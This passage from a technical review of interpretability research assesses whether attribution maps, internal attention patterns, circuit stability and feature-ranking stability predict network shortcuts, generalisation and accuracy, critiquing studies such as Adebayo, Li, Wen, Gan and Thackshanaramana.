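They then compared attribution maps using SSIM, treating values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays. In each cell, the first figure is the range for plain, smoothed and integrated gradients, and the second is for guided backpropagation.

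| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map and the shortcut's true position, on images with the shortcut | 0.65–0.67; 0.81 | 0.19–0.21; 0.13 |
| Shortcut network's map and sound network's map, on images without the shortcut | 0.35–0.39; 0.75 | 0.24–0.29; 0.64 |
| Shortcut network's map and sound network's map, on images with the shortcut | 0.51–0.55; 0.68 | 0.47–0.49; 0.51 |

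The maps located the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they did not locate the blur well. They can therefore help someone check for a suspected tag, but are of little use for checking for a suspected blur, even on images that contain it.

False alarms were also common. When a sound network received an image with a tag, its map partly matched the tag's position (SSIM between 0.46 and 0.61). Similarly, a sound network's map highlighted the box in the images of crosses.

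Someone who does not know about the tag may see only images without it. The researchers conclude that the maps do not reveal the problem in that case, but the figures are hard to interpret. The maps of the two kinds of network did differ, with only weak similarity for three of the four methods. However, the maps of two sound networks can also differ a lot if the networks have different random seeds, and the tables do not include that comparison. An inspector would also need to know which differences indicate a shortcut.

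Two other types of explanation had the same limitation. One of these, TCAV, measures how strongly a network's output responds to a concept the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as particular bones of the hand, they found no significant difference between sound networks and those using shortcuts.

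Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a prediction. One score for these explanations is the share of those images that belong to the same class as the test image. This score rose when networks relied on a shortcut, so a team using it to select models would have favoured the faulty networks.

### When people judge the explanations

The researchers also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed networks from 1 (definitely would not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely would). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some received a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. The table shows the median ratings.

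| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Smoothed gradients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group using TCAV clearly rejected the shortcut networks, and only when given a warning. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations are ineffective in practice. At the least, it shows that a person's approval of a map doesn't prove that a network is sound.

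But choosing between networks is easier than deciding whether one is good enough. Even without a warning, people who saw smoothed gradients or TCAV gave the sound network a median rating of 4 and the shortcut network a median of 3. People who saw no explanation gave both networks a median of 4. A team using either type of explanation to compare the two networks might therefore have chosen correctly. This is only weak evidence, because the medians are coarse and the study tested recommendations rather than choices between pairs.

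### Signs that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations may contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can perceive. For each of several shortcuts, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut planted and 100 without, on two collections of simple artificial shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the kind of network from its explanations, and tested it on 60 networks not used in its training, where guessing would be right half the time.

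With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on the first collection and at least 98% of the time on the second. On the second, it was almost as accurate with images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to unrelated classes. The maps for these images showed nothing a person could recognise as a warning.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures used in the 2022 study. When they replaced the maps with noise, the measure for finding a known shortcut fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. SSIM values can therefore be high for reasons unrelated to the network, at least on their simple images.

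Their result counters the claim that maps contain no trace of an unknown shortcut, but it doesn't give teams a practical detector. The researchers trained the classifier on 140 networks they had already labelled as having or lacking the same shortcut, and a team with an unknown shortcut has no such labels. The experiments did not test whether a classifier trained on one shortcut would recognise another.

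### When the tester has a suspect

Explanations are more promising for checking known shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues advise making maps for images that contain the suspected feature, and for the class it might indicate. If the feature is visible and the map does not highlight it, the suspicion weakens. If the map does highlight it, the team still needs to check, because maps of sound networks often highlighted the tag too.

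A team can check whether a network relies on a suspected feature by adding it to images that lack it and counting how many predictions change, as the researchers did to sort their networks. This test measures reliance directly, gives a comparable number for each candidate network, and works for a blur that no map reveals. Once a team suspects a feature, it hardly needs the map to choose between networks. The map can be more useful earlier, for finding features to test, as it was with the copyright tag in the horse photographs.

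## Internal patterns that predict behaviour on unseen data

A team that suspects a particular shortcut can test for it by changing the inputs, and may also be able to look for it inside the network. On the targeted-prediction view, researchers work out what trace a suspected rule should leave inside the network on familiar inputs, then use that trace to predict how the network will treat unfamiliar ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, argues that all claims about a network's workings should be tested this way, by predicting when the network will generalise and when it will fail.

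### Two rules for the same brackets

Li and colleagues trained small networks to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules gave the right label for every training string. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to close an earlier opening bracket, as in arithmetic.

Both rules can be defined using a running count that goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing one. The counting rule requires the count to end at 0, and the nesting rule also requires that it never fall below 0.

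| String | Running count | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where such strings appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Training and validation |
| `)(((` | −1, 0, 1, 2 | False | False | Training and validation |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | Test under distribution shift |

The two rules gave the same label to every training string, half of them true and half false, so a network could label them all correctly using either rule. The distribution-shift test used 1,000 strings that the rules label differently.

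The networks were Transformers, the design behind most language models. A Transformer's attention heads pass information between positions in the string. For each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, and positions with more weight contribute more. The researchers varied the number of layers (one to three), the number of heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. For each combination, they trained 15 networks that differed only in their random seeds, for a total of 270. All reached at least 99% accuracy on the validation strings.

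On the unfamiliar strings, 66 of the 270 networks (24%) followed the counting rule every time, and 28 (10%) followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 followed a cruder rule that the experiment was not designed to test, and labelled a string true if it began with an opening bracket. These 18 can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. The other 158 networks were less consistent.

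In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the order of the training data changed the share of answers that fitted the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points. This is a small-scale example of underspecification, and validation accuracy did not reveal it.

### Attention heads that track nesting

If a network follows the nesting rule, something inside it might distinguish the positions where the running count is below 0. Li and colleagues call these positions violations. In `)(((`, only the first bracket is a violation. They looked at each head's attention from the end of the string, where the network produces its label. They counted a head as tracking violations in a string if every violation had more weight than every other position, or if every violation had less.

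A head counted as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the strings containing both kinds of position. Some of these heads were violation-detecting and always gave more weight to violations. The more common sign-matching heads gave more weight to violations if the count was negative at the end of the string, and to the other positions otherwise. None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head or learned the nesting rule.

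The researchers could find these hierarchical heads using familiar strings alone. They predicted that a network with at least one such head would follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, which they defined as giving the nesting answer more than half the time. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head met that threshold. But only 68% of the networks that favoured nesting had such a head, so its absence was much weaker evidence than its presence.

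The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because two-layer networks tended to favour nesting anyway. Every two-layer network with the strongest weight decay did so, which left nothing for the heads to add there. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the heads predicted more than the training settings did. The table shows the AUROC for identifying networks that follow the nesting rule. In the first test, the predictors learned from 150 networks and classified the other 120. In the second, they classified 30 networks that shared a combination of depth and weight decay absent from the networks they had learned from.

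| Predictor | Random split of the networks | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On the random split, the training settings predicted the rule better than the heads did. A team that already had behavioural results from many similar networks would not have needed to examine a new network's internals to predict its rule.

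The design of the second test made the settings' fall to 0.54 almost inevitable, because the 30 networks being ranked differed only in width and random seeds, and width had no significant effect on the rule. But a team that has trained one recipe several times and has to pick a network is in the same situation, and here the heads were still informative. In each combination of depth and weight decay that produced a wide range of behaviour, the typical network without a hierarchical head gave fewer nesting answers than about three quarters of those with one.

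### The same test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 79 larger Transformers that turned statements into questions. For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, because they are the same word in the training sentences. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

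The researchers looked in the first three layers for attention heads that, just before the question began, gave the main auxiliary more than 0.2 of their attention on at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found at least one such head in 59 of the 79 networks. Of those 59, 76% favoured the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of all the networks that favoured the rule had such a head.

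These percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 networks with the head and 8 of the 20 without it favoured the main-clause rule, or 53 of the 79 in total. Using the head to predict the rule would have been right for 57 networks (72%), compared with 53 (67%) for always guessing the main-clause rule. Checking for the head would therefore improve a team's choice only modestly. All 79 networks had the same design and training settings, so differences in settings can't explain the result.

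### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

An internal pattern is predictive if its presence helps forecast what a network will do. It is causally faithful if the network's behaviour depends on it in the way researchers claim. Researchers usually test for faithfulness by ablation, which means disabling the pattern and checking whether the behaviour changes.

Li and colleagues ablated the bracket networks by making every head spread its attention evenly over the available positions. In networks with violation-detecting heads, this reduced the share of nesting answers on unfamiliar strings, as one would expect if the heads helped to apply the nesting rule. In networks with sign-matching heads, it increased the share. The presence of sign-matching heads was therefore a good predictor that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though the heads made it follow the rule less often. Ablating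 one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

The researchers suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They compare their method to a correlational study in genetics. People with red hair tend to respond differently to painkillers, so hair colour helps predict the response, but dyeing someone's hair would not change it.

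The suppression appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, but a team making a forecast would have to classify them on familiar strings. A quarter of the sign-matching heads found that way switched to favouring violations on the unfamiliar strings. With this classification, ablating either type of head tended to reduce nesting. The heads that a team could use for forecasting therefore seem to have supported the rule more often than the headline result suggests.

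In the question networks, ablating the predictive heads changed the answers by less than one percentage point on average. The heads may have had no part in applying the rule, or other parts of the network may have compensated for their loss. Li and colleagues call a negative ablation result weak evidence against a mechanism. In the bracket networks, ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones.

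### The case against reading attention patterns

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, had already argued that attention patterns can be a poor guide to what a network computes. They studied Transformers that predict the next bracket in properly nested strings with two types of bracket. For a simplified class of two-layer Transformers, they proved that, under mild conditions, perfect prediction at any length requires a balance:

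(contribution of an opening bracket) + (contribution of its closing bracket) = 0

The proof inserts more and more matched pairs of brackets into a string. A matched pair should have no effect on what comes next. If each pair leaves even a small remainder, the remainders add up until they obscure which bracket is still open, and the network can't predict correctly.

Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including a uniform one. Suppose there is only one type of bracket, a head gives every position equal weight, and each opening bracket contributes +1 and each closing bracket −1. Matched pairs cancel, so the head's output is negative exactly when the running count is negative. A later layer could then check for negative values, so a network could follow the nesting rule even if its attention maps don't reflect it.

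Ordinary training also produced very different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained networks from 40 random starting points, and all of the networks reached at least 97% accuracy. The average squared difference between their attention patterns on the same string was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random. Wen and colleagues also proved that a large random Transformer can be pruned in two ways to closely approximate two networks that do different things, even when any one chosen weight matrix is identical in both pruned versions. Inspecting only one component can therefore be misleading.

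Li and colleagues reply that they are not trying to identify the mechanism. The proofs show that a network can nest without an attention pattern that reveals it, but the pattern can still be used to predict nesting as long as it is more common in networks that nest than in those that don't. The proofs also help explain why a third of the nesting networks had no hierarchical head.

This reply is sound for the networks they studied. But researchers who don't know why a pattern accompanies a rule have little reason to expect the same correlation in networks with a different design or training method. They would have to establish it again for each new family of networks.

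Wen and colleagues also describe an internal measure that does predict behaviour. They measured how far each network departed from the balance condition, then tested it on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Networks that departed further from balance were less accurate on the long strings, and adding a training penalty that encouraged balance improved accuracy. The measure comes from a theory of what the whole network must do, whereas the methods they criticise inspect one part at a time.

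### Predicting errors from causal features

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) give causality a larger role. They asked whether they could tell from the internals of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model, which of its answers were wrong. In one of their five tasks, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two bounds. Earlier work had located internal values that the model uses to solve this task.

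Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, copies such a value from the new question into the model while it processes other questions it is known to answer correctly. If the model's answers change as the copied value implies, the model has probably worked out the new question properly; otherwise, its answer to that question is suspect.

The researchers then changed details that should not matter. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign reduced the model's accuracy on the price task from 96% to 91%. Counterfactual simulation distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86. The best measure based on the model's confidence scored 0.63, as did a classifier trained on the model's activations at the last word of the prompt. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten such changes across the five tasks.

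Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues disagree, because some of their predictive heads had no detectable effect on the rule or worked against it. Much of the difference comes from what each team was predicting. Huang and colleagues predicted errors on individual questions within one model, where an unused feature may correlate with correct answers on familiar questions but stop doing so when the wording changes. Li and colleagues compared many networks, where an unused feature can still be a clue to how a network developed, much as hair colour is a clue to a person's genes.

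The word "only" is therefore too strong for comparisons between networks, at least in the bracket task. A feature's causal influence is also not enough to make it a good predictor. Huang and colleagues found some early-layer features that strongly affected the model's answers but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

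Counterfactual simulation requires a known mechanism for the task, which limits its use in choosing between networks. Researchers know only part of the mechanism for MMLU, a mixed set of exam questions, and on familiar MMLU prompts the method did no better than confidence. The experiments mostly used a single model, so they don't show whether the method would rank several models correctly.

### Circuit stability

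*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes a score that needs less knowledge of the rule. A circuit is the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. Sun measures how much the network's performance changes when each connection is disabled, ranks the connections by importance, and repeats this for different versions of a task. Circuit stability is the average rank correlation between the versions. A network that adds numbers by one general method should rely on much the same connections whether the numbers are short or long.

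Sun tested this on Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, with 64 kinds of addition problem that differed in how many digits each number had. The model used noticeably different circuits depending on whether the longer number came first or second, even though the order does not change the sum. Its accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

Greater stability is not always better, so a team needs to know when the circuit ought to stay the same. In a test of logical expressions with another small model, phi-1.5, adding brackets to expressions that contained only "not" should have changed nothing, but the model switched circuits and its performance fell by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", brackets could change the right answer, so a change of circuit was appropriate, and performance held up. Sun's experiments each compared versions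 of a task within only one or two models, so they do not show that models with more stable circuits generalise better than others.

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared 13 language models on sums written in numerals and in words. Median accuracy was 87% for numerals, 36% for English words, 18% for Spanish and 7% for Italian. For each model, they identified the 1% of units that mattered most for sums in numerals, did the same for each language, and measured the overlap.

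Models with more overlap were more accurate on the sums written in words. The correlation was 0.75 for English, 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, although the Italian figure was not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for English runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. The correlations are not adjusted for model size or general ability, and stronger models might have both more overlap and better accuracy.

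The researchers could also predict which individual sums a model would get wrong. A model almost always failed on a sum in words when it barely used its numeral circuit. It was more likely to succeed when it used the circuit, but still often failed, so circuit use predicts failure better than success. Circuit use added some predictive information beyond the model's uncertainty about its next word, although that uncertainty alone predicted errors at least as well as circuit use did. Copying activations directly into the circuit gave similar results, which suggests that the circuit helps produce the answers.

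Circuit scores depend heavily on how researchers find the circuits. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Circuits built from large components would look highly stable, because the same components recurred across examples of a task. But with one common method, disabling another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as disabling the task's own circuit. The stable parts were mostly general components that the model used across tasks. Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to their tasks but changed from example to example. The circuits that two methods found for the same task also overlapped less than the circuits that one method found for two different tasks.

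*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one version of a task often does not explain the model's behaviour on another version. This could mean that the model generalises poorly, or that it has several sound methods for the same task.

### Specific patterns and general scores

A specific hypothesis about what a head tracks can distinguish heads that have the same salience entropy. For example, on the training string `)(((`, one head might give 0.7 of its attention to the first bracket and 0.1 to each of the others, while a second head favours the last bracket in the same way. Both have the same entropy, as with the four-cell maps, but only the first head tracks violations in this string, because the first bracket is the only violation. A head that always attends to the first bracket would also pass this test, so Li and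 colleagues require the pattern to recur across strings with violations in different places.

Their results also show that general measures can work. The five general attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, even though they weren't based on any hypothesis about nesting. But nobody could have said beforehand which values of these statistics meant nesting, so the researchers had to train a classifier on networks whose behaviour under the shift they already knew. For violations, the hypothesis specified in advance which values meant nesting.

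*Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (2026) offers another general measure, which compares a network's internal decision patterns on training examples with those on unseen examples. It requires no hypothesis about the rule, but it does require examples from the new conditions.

The main limitation of the bracket and question experiments is that the researchers knew the candidate rules in advance and built the training data around them. They could also generate strings on which the rules disagreed, and a team that can do this should run its networks on those strings. Forecasting from internals would be most useful when a team can't produce such inputs or doesn't know the right answers to them, but then it will usually be less sure which rules to consider. Even in the bracket task, 18 networks used a rule other than the two the data was designed to separate. Li and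 colleagues also caution that individual heads may matter less in larger networks, which would make such patterns harder to find.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) proposes a competition in which entrants predict whether a language model that has solved a mathematical olympiad problem would still solve altered versions of it. In a trial with one model of 8 billion parameters, a classifier trained on the model's internal activations was right 58% of the time and one based on signs of the model's uncertainty was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

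## Whether explanation scores rise and fall with accuracy

Researchers can forecast from specific internal patterns only when they have a particular rule in mind. General scores such as salience entropy, stability and annotation overlap must be related to reliability more broadly, and their relationship with accuracy is the easiest to check. On the diagnostic view, explanation scores and accuracy should rise together, because a network that has learned the right evidence should both predict accurately and have good explanations, whereas the separate-property view gives no reason to expect this.

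Experiments on single tasks have had mixed results. Jia and colleagues found positive correlations between accuracy and annotation overlap, while Majdandzic and colleagues found none between accuracy and the clarity of DNA maps. Several broader studies have tested stability, mostly on tabular data, in which each example is a row of named features such as age or income. Explanations there usually rank the features by importance, and researchers measure stability by comparing the rankings.

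### A large test of stability

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) compared 13 ways of ranking features, based on six kinds of model: two linear models, a decision tree, a random forest, a small neural network and XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. They used 13 classification datasets and 13 regression datasets (in which the model predicts a number), and split each one at random 100 times, training on 70% of the examples and testing on the rest.

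Their main measure of interpretation stability compares the top ten features from two training runs:

overlap = (s₁/1 + s₂/2 + … + s₁₀/10) / 10

Here s₁ is 1 if both rankings have the same feature in first place and 0 otherwise, s₂ is the number of features that appear in the top two of both rankings, and so on. Disagreement near the top lowers the score most. For example, the rankings "age, income, debt" and "income, age, debt" have an overlap of (0/1 + 2/2 + 3/3) / 3, or 0.67, even though they contain the same features.

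The researchers measured prediction stability in classification by checking how often each example received the same label across the runs that tested it. The score is 1 if the label never changed and 0.5 if the model gave two labels equally often.

For each dataset, Gan and colleagues plotted interpretation stability against accuracy, with one point per ranking method, and fitted a line. Only two of the classification datasets had a statistically significant slope after correction for multiple tests. They also fitted a line for each ranking method across the datasets, and none of those slopes was significant. Prediction stability, however, rose significantly with accuracy on 11 of the 13 classification datasets. The regression datasets also showed little connection between accuracy and interpretation stability, but they showed a weaker link between accuracy and prediction stability than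 the classification datasets did.

Accurate classifiers almost inevitably make stable predictions, because a model that is right 99% of the time must label most examples the same way in every run. Accuracy does not constrain the ranking of features in the same way. The two linear models in the study, a linear support vector machine and a penalised logistic regression, agreed on about 92% of labels, but the average overlap between their feature rankings was only 0.34.

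Gan and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretation stability are not associated, but their results are too imprecise to support so strong a claim. In the regression tasks, the lines for individual ranking methods all appeared to slope upwards, although every corrected p-value was 1. If the correction covered 13 methods, a correlation of about 0.5 across 13 datasets could produce a corrected p-value of 1.

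The number of features also affects the score. Two random rankings of 13 features, as in the study's wine dataset, have an expected overlap of 0.42. For a cancer dataset with 13,244 features, it is close to zero. This may partly explain why the wine rankings had a stability of around 0.9 even though the predictions were only moderately accurate. Such differences between datasets could hide a real link between the score and accuracy.

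The comparison also differs from the choice a team faces, because a team would normally use one method to explain all its candidates. In the study, four of the 13 ranking methods explained the same kind of neural network, so they shared its accuracy but could differ in stability. The researchers also trained the classification networks for only two passes through the data, so the study provides little evidence about well-trained networks.

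### Opposite results from two designs

In *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) found a trade-off between stability and accuracy. They compared two algorithms for decision trees, two for if-then rules and three for linear models on ten datasets. For each algorithm and dataset, they trained 50 models on overlapping portions of the data and recorded which features each model used. They measured stability as the average correlation between these records over all pairs of models. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

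The models' ranking by stability was roughly the reverse of their ranking by accuracy. Linear models were the most stable and the least accurate, while decision trees were among the most accurate and the least stable. Guidotti and Ruggieri conclude that a team has to trade stability against accuracy.

Guidotti and Ruggieri's stability score accounts for part of this trade-off. Ridge regression, one of the linear methods, gives nearly every feature some weight, so two ridge models will use the same features even if their weights are very different. When they compared the order of the weights instead, ridge regression was generally less stable than lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero. Training a tree involves choosing which features to split on, and a small change in the data can replace one feature with another that carries similar information.

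The F1 scores of more stable models fell less between training and test data, so by this measure they overfit less. But a model can overfit less and still make worse predictions. For example, a model that scores 0.70 in training and 0.69 in testing overfits less than one that scores 0.95 and 0.85, but the second model is the better choice for getting correct answers.

In *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, Liu and Udell (2020) found the opposite, that interpretations were better when accuracy was higher. They lowered accuracy by training models on smaller and smaller shares of the data, using 25 datasets, four kinds of model and 200 random samples at each size. They grouped the results into low, medium and high accuracy, with boundaries at F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.8.

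Liu and Udell use two measures. One is a stability score that gives extra weight to changes near the top of the ranking. The other, pMode, is the share of runs that produce the most common ranking of the top three features. They use pMode as an upper limit on the probability that a run finds the true ranking. If the most common ranking appears in 60% of runs, the true ranking appears in at most 60%, whether or not it is the most common one. A low pMode therefore shows that the rankings are unreliable, but a high one can't show that they are right, because the same wrong ranking may keep appearing.

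Both measures rose with accuracy, for rankings of a whole model and of single predictions, but the amount of training data could explain both trends. Small samples differ more from one another by chance, so they produce worse predictions and less consistent rankings. A team choosing among candidates trained on the same data would not benefit from this relation.

Both studies could be right, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a linear model trained on a small sample has an accuracy of 0.70 and a stability of 0.6, and a tree has 0.74 and 0.3. With ten times as much data, the linear model reaches 0.80 and 0.9, and the tree reaches 0.84 and 0.6. Stability rises with accuracy for each kind of model, as Liu and Udell found, but the more accurate model is less stable at each sample size, as Guidotti and Ruggieri found. Across all four points, the relation between accuracy and stability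 is weaker than it is within each kind of model.

### Different explanations at equal accuracy

Equally accurate models can rely on different features, particularly when two features carry nearly the same information, such as the radius and perimeter of a tumour. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2025) looked for distinct groups of explanations among such models. One experiment used a breast-cancer dataset and logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. For each of ten random splits of the data, Bensmail trained 1,000 models with different regularisation strengths, computed each model's average SHAP values, and grouped similar explanations with a clustering algorithm.

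The algorithm found two clusters in every split. In one split, the clusters contained 663 and 337 models, each with an average accuracy of 0.962. Logistic regressions trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, also formed two clusters with nearly equal accuracy in every split. Random forests trained on the breast-cancer data also fell into separate groups.

In another split of the breast-cancer data, Bensmail compared a typical model from each cluster. Both models were right about 95% of the time overall, but for one patient with a malignant tumour, one model gave a 72% probability of malignancy and the other gave 4%.

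But the logistic regressions differed because of their regularisation strength, not because of chance in retraining. When Bensmail fixed the regularisation strength, the explanations formed a single cluster. This is expected because this kind of logistic regression has a single best solution for given data and settings, and the software found it without any randomness. Bensmail's claim that models with identical settings can fall into different clusters is therefore hard to accept. It also conflicts with the plots for the breast-cancer data, where the explanations change smoothly with regularisation strength.

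The clusters may also be less distinct than they seem. The algorithm tested only groupings of two to eight clusters, so it would divide even a continuous range of explanations unless they were nearly identical. The experiment still shows that an ordinary training setting can change a model's explanation without changing its accuracy.

In the split with 663 and 337 models, choosing the model whose explanation is most similar to the others would tend to favour the larger cluster, whose models were no more accurate than those in the smaller one. Averaging all the explanations would not help either, because the average fell between the clusters, where there were few models.

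### Agreement within and between model families

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) tested whether models of different families, such as trees and linear models, explain the same prediction in the same way. The study used four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets. For test examples to which all five models gave the same label, it compared the SHAP rankings of every pair of models, making 93,510 comparisons. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

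The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons. The models often disagreed about important features, since their sets of top three features differed in about 77% of comparisons.

The form of the models explains some of the gap. In a linear model, the SHAP value of a feature is

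weight × (feature's value − feature's average value)

so it does not depend on any other feature. A tree can learn that work experience raises income much more for people with a degree. Its SHAP value for experience then depends on whether the person has a degree, even when the tree and the linear model predict the same income group.

Thackshanaramana also ran a comparison that included neural networks.

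| Families compared | Average correlation | Pairs with a correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Neural and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agreed only slightly more than a neural network and a tree did. Model family therefore explains much of the disagreement between trees and linear models, but little of that involving neural networks. Thackshanaramana suggests that networks trained on the same data reach different solutions depending on the random seed, and acknowledges that this complicates the paper's main claim.

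A further experiment tested whether chance in training explains the gap between families. XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. This is weak evidence against chance, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling and the seeds probably produced identical models. The size of the gap depends on the explanation method. It was 0.08 with LIME on five datasets, compared with 0.26 with SHAP in the main experiment.

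These results limit the use of retraining stability for comparing different kinds of model. Ranking the three families by the agreement within each would put linear models first and neural networks last. But in the main experiment, logistic regression had the lowest average accuracy, at 0.792, while the tree-based models averaged between 0.818 and 0.827. Retraining stability is easier to interpret when all the recipes produce the same kind of model, but even then a low score may reflect interchangeable features.

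Thackshanaramana also proposes using agreement to decide whether to trust the explanation of a single prediction. A fifth model's explanation agreed with those of four other models 89% of the time when the four had an average correlation above 0.7, and 34% of the time when the average was below 0.5. The method applies only where the models already agree on the label, and Thackshanaramana did not test whether those labels were more often correct when the explanations agreed.

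Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2022) proposed two measures for image networks in *How Good is your Explanation?* They trained several networks on different parts of the same dataset and compared their attribution maps for each image. Mean generalisability (MeGe) is high if networks that classify an image correctly have similar maps. Relative consistency (ReCo) is high if maps differ more when one network is right and the other wrong than when both are right. Networks that produced the same map whatever they predicted would have a high MeGe but a ReCo of about zero.

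Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues found that 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does, scored higher on both measures than ordinary networks of similar accuracy. This limit prevents the steep fluctuations in output that make gradient maps noisy. As with the exponential functions in the DNA networks, a design choice improved the explanations without a matching change in accuracy.

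### How well people understand a network's features

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used tests with people to compare the interpretability of six vision transformers, which are image networks that use the Transformer design. Two had learned from labelled images. The other four (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3) were foundation models, general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to separate each network's internal activity into many features, then selected the features that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of images.

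In one task, participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, then clicked where they thought it would appear in a new image. A score of 50 is chance level and 100 is the maximum. In the other task, participants described the feature in words, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions fitted the images and agreed with one another. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

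Colin and colleagues found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any of the benchmarks they examined. The larger of the two networks trained on labels scored 86 on the clicking task, while the foundation models of the same size scored 79.7 (CLIP), 79.6 (DINOv3), 71.4 (SigLIP) and 71 (DINOv2). The foundation models' descriptions were also worse on both measures. Features were easier to understand in networks where they responded to small, well-defined areas, and in networks whose internal categories broadly matched people's.

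Six networks are too few to rule out a moderate relation, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The researchers also chose features for their importance in classifying ImageNet pictures. This may have favoured the networks trained on labels, whose features may suit that task particularly well.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, although it had the lowest score on the clicking task and the least agreement between descriptions. A team that asked people which network seemed easiest to understand could therefore choose one that those people often misunderstood.

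Colin and colleagues also found a problem with an earlier test, in which people chose which of two new images would activate a feature. When the researchers replaced the informative example images with almost uninformative ones, people should have been right half the time. Instead, they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, probably because they could rule out one of the options. The ResNet-50 had seemed more interpretable because its original score was 83%, compared with 80% for the transformer, but the transformer's score rose more when people had useful examples.

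### What would settle the disagreement

The studies disagree partly because they compare different groups of models and use different scores.

| Study | Models compared | Score | Relation to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Udell | Four kinds of model, trained on more or less data | Stability of feature rankings | Positive |
| Guidotti and Ruggieri | Trees, rules and linear models | Stability of the set of features used | Roughly opposite |
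| Gan and colleagues | Six kinds of model with 13 ranking methods | Overlap of the top ten features | Not significant in most tests |
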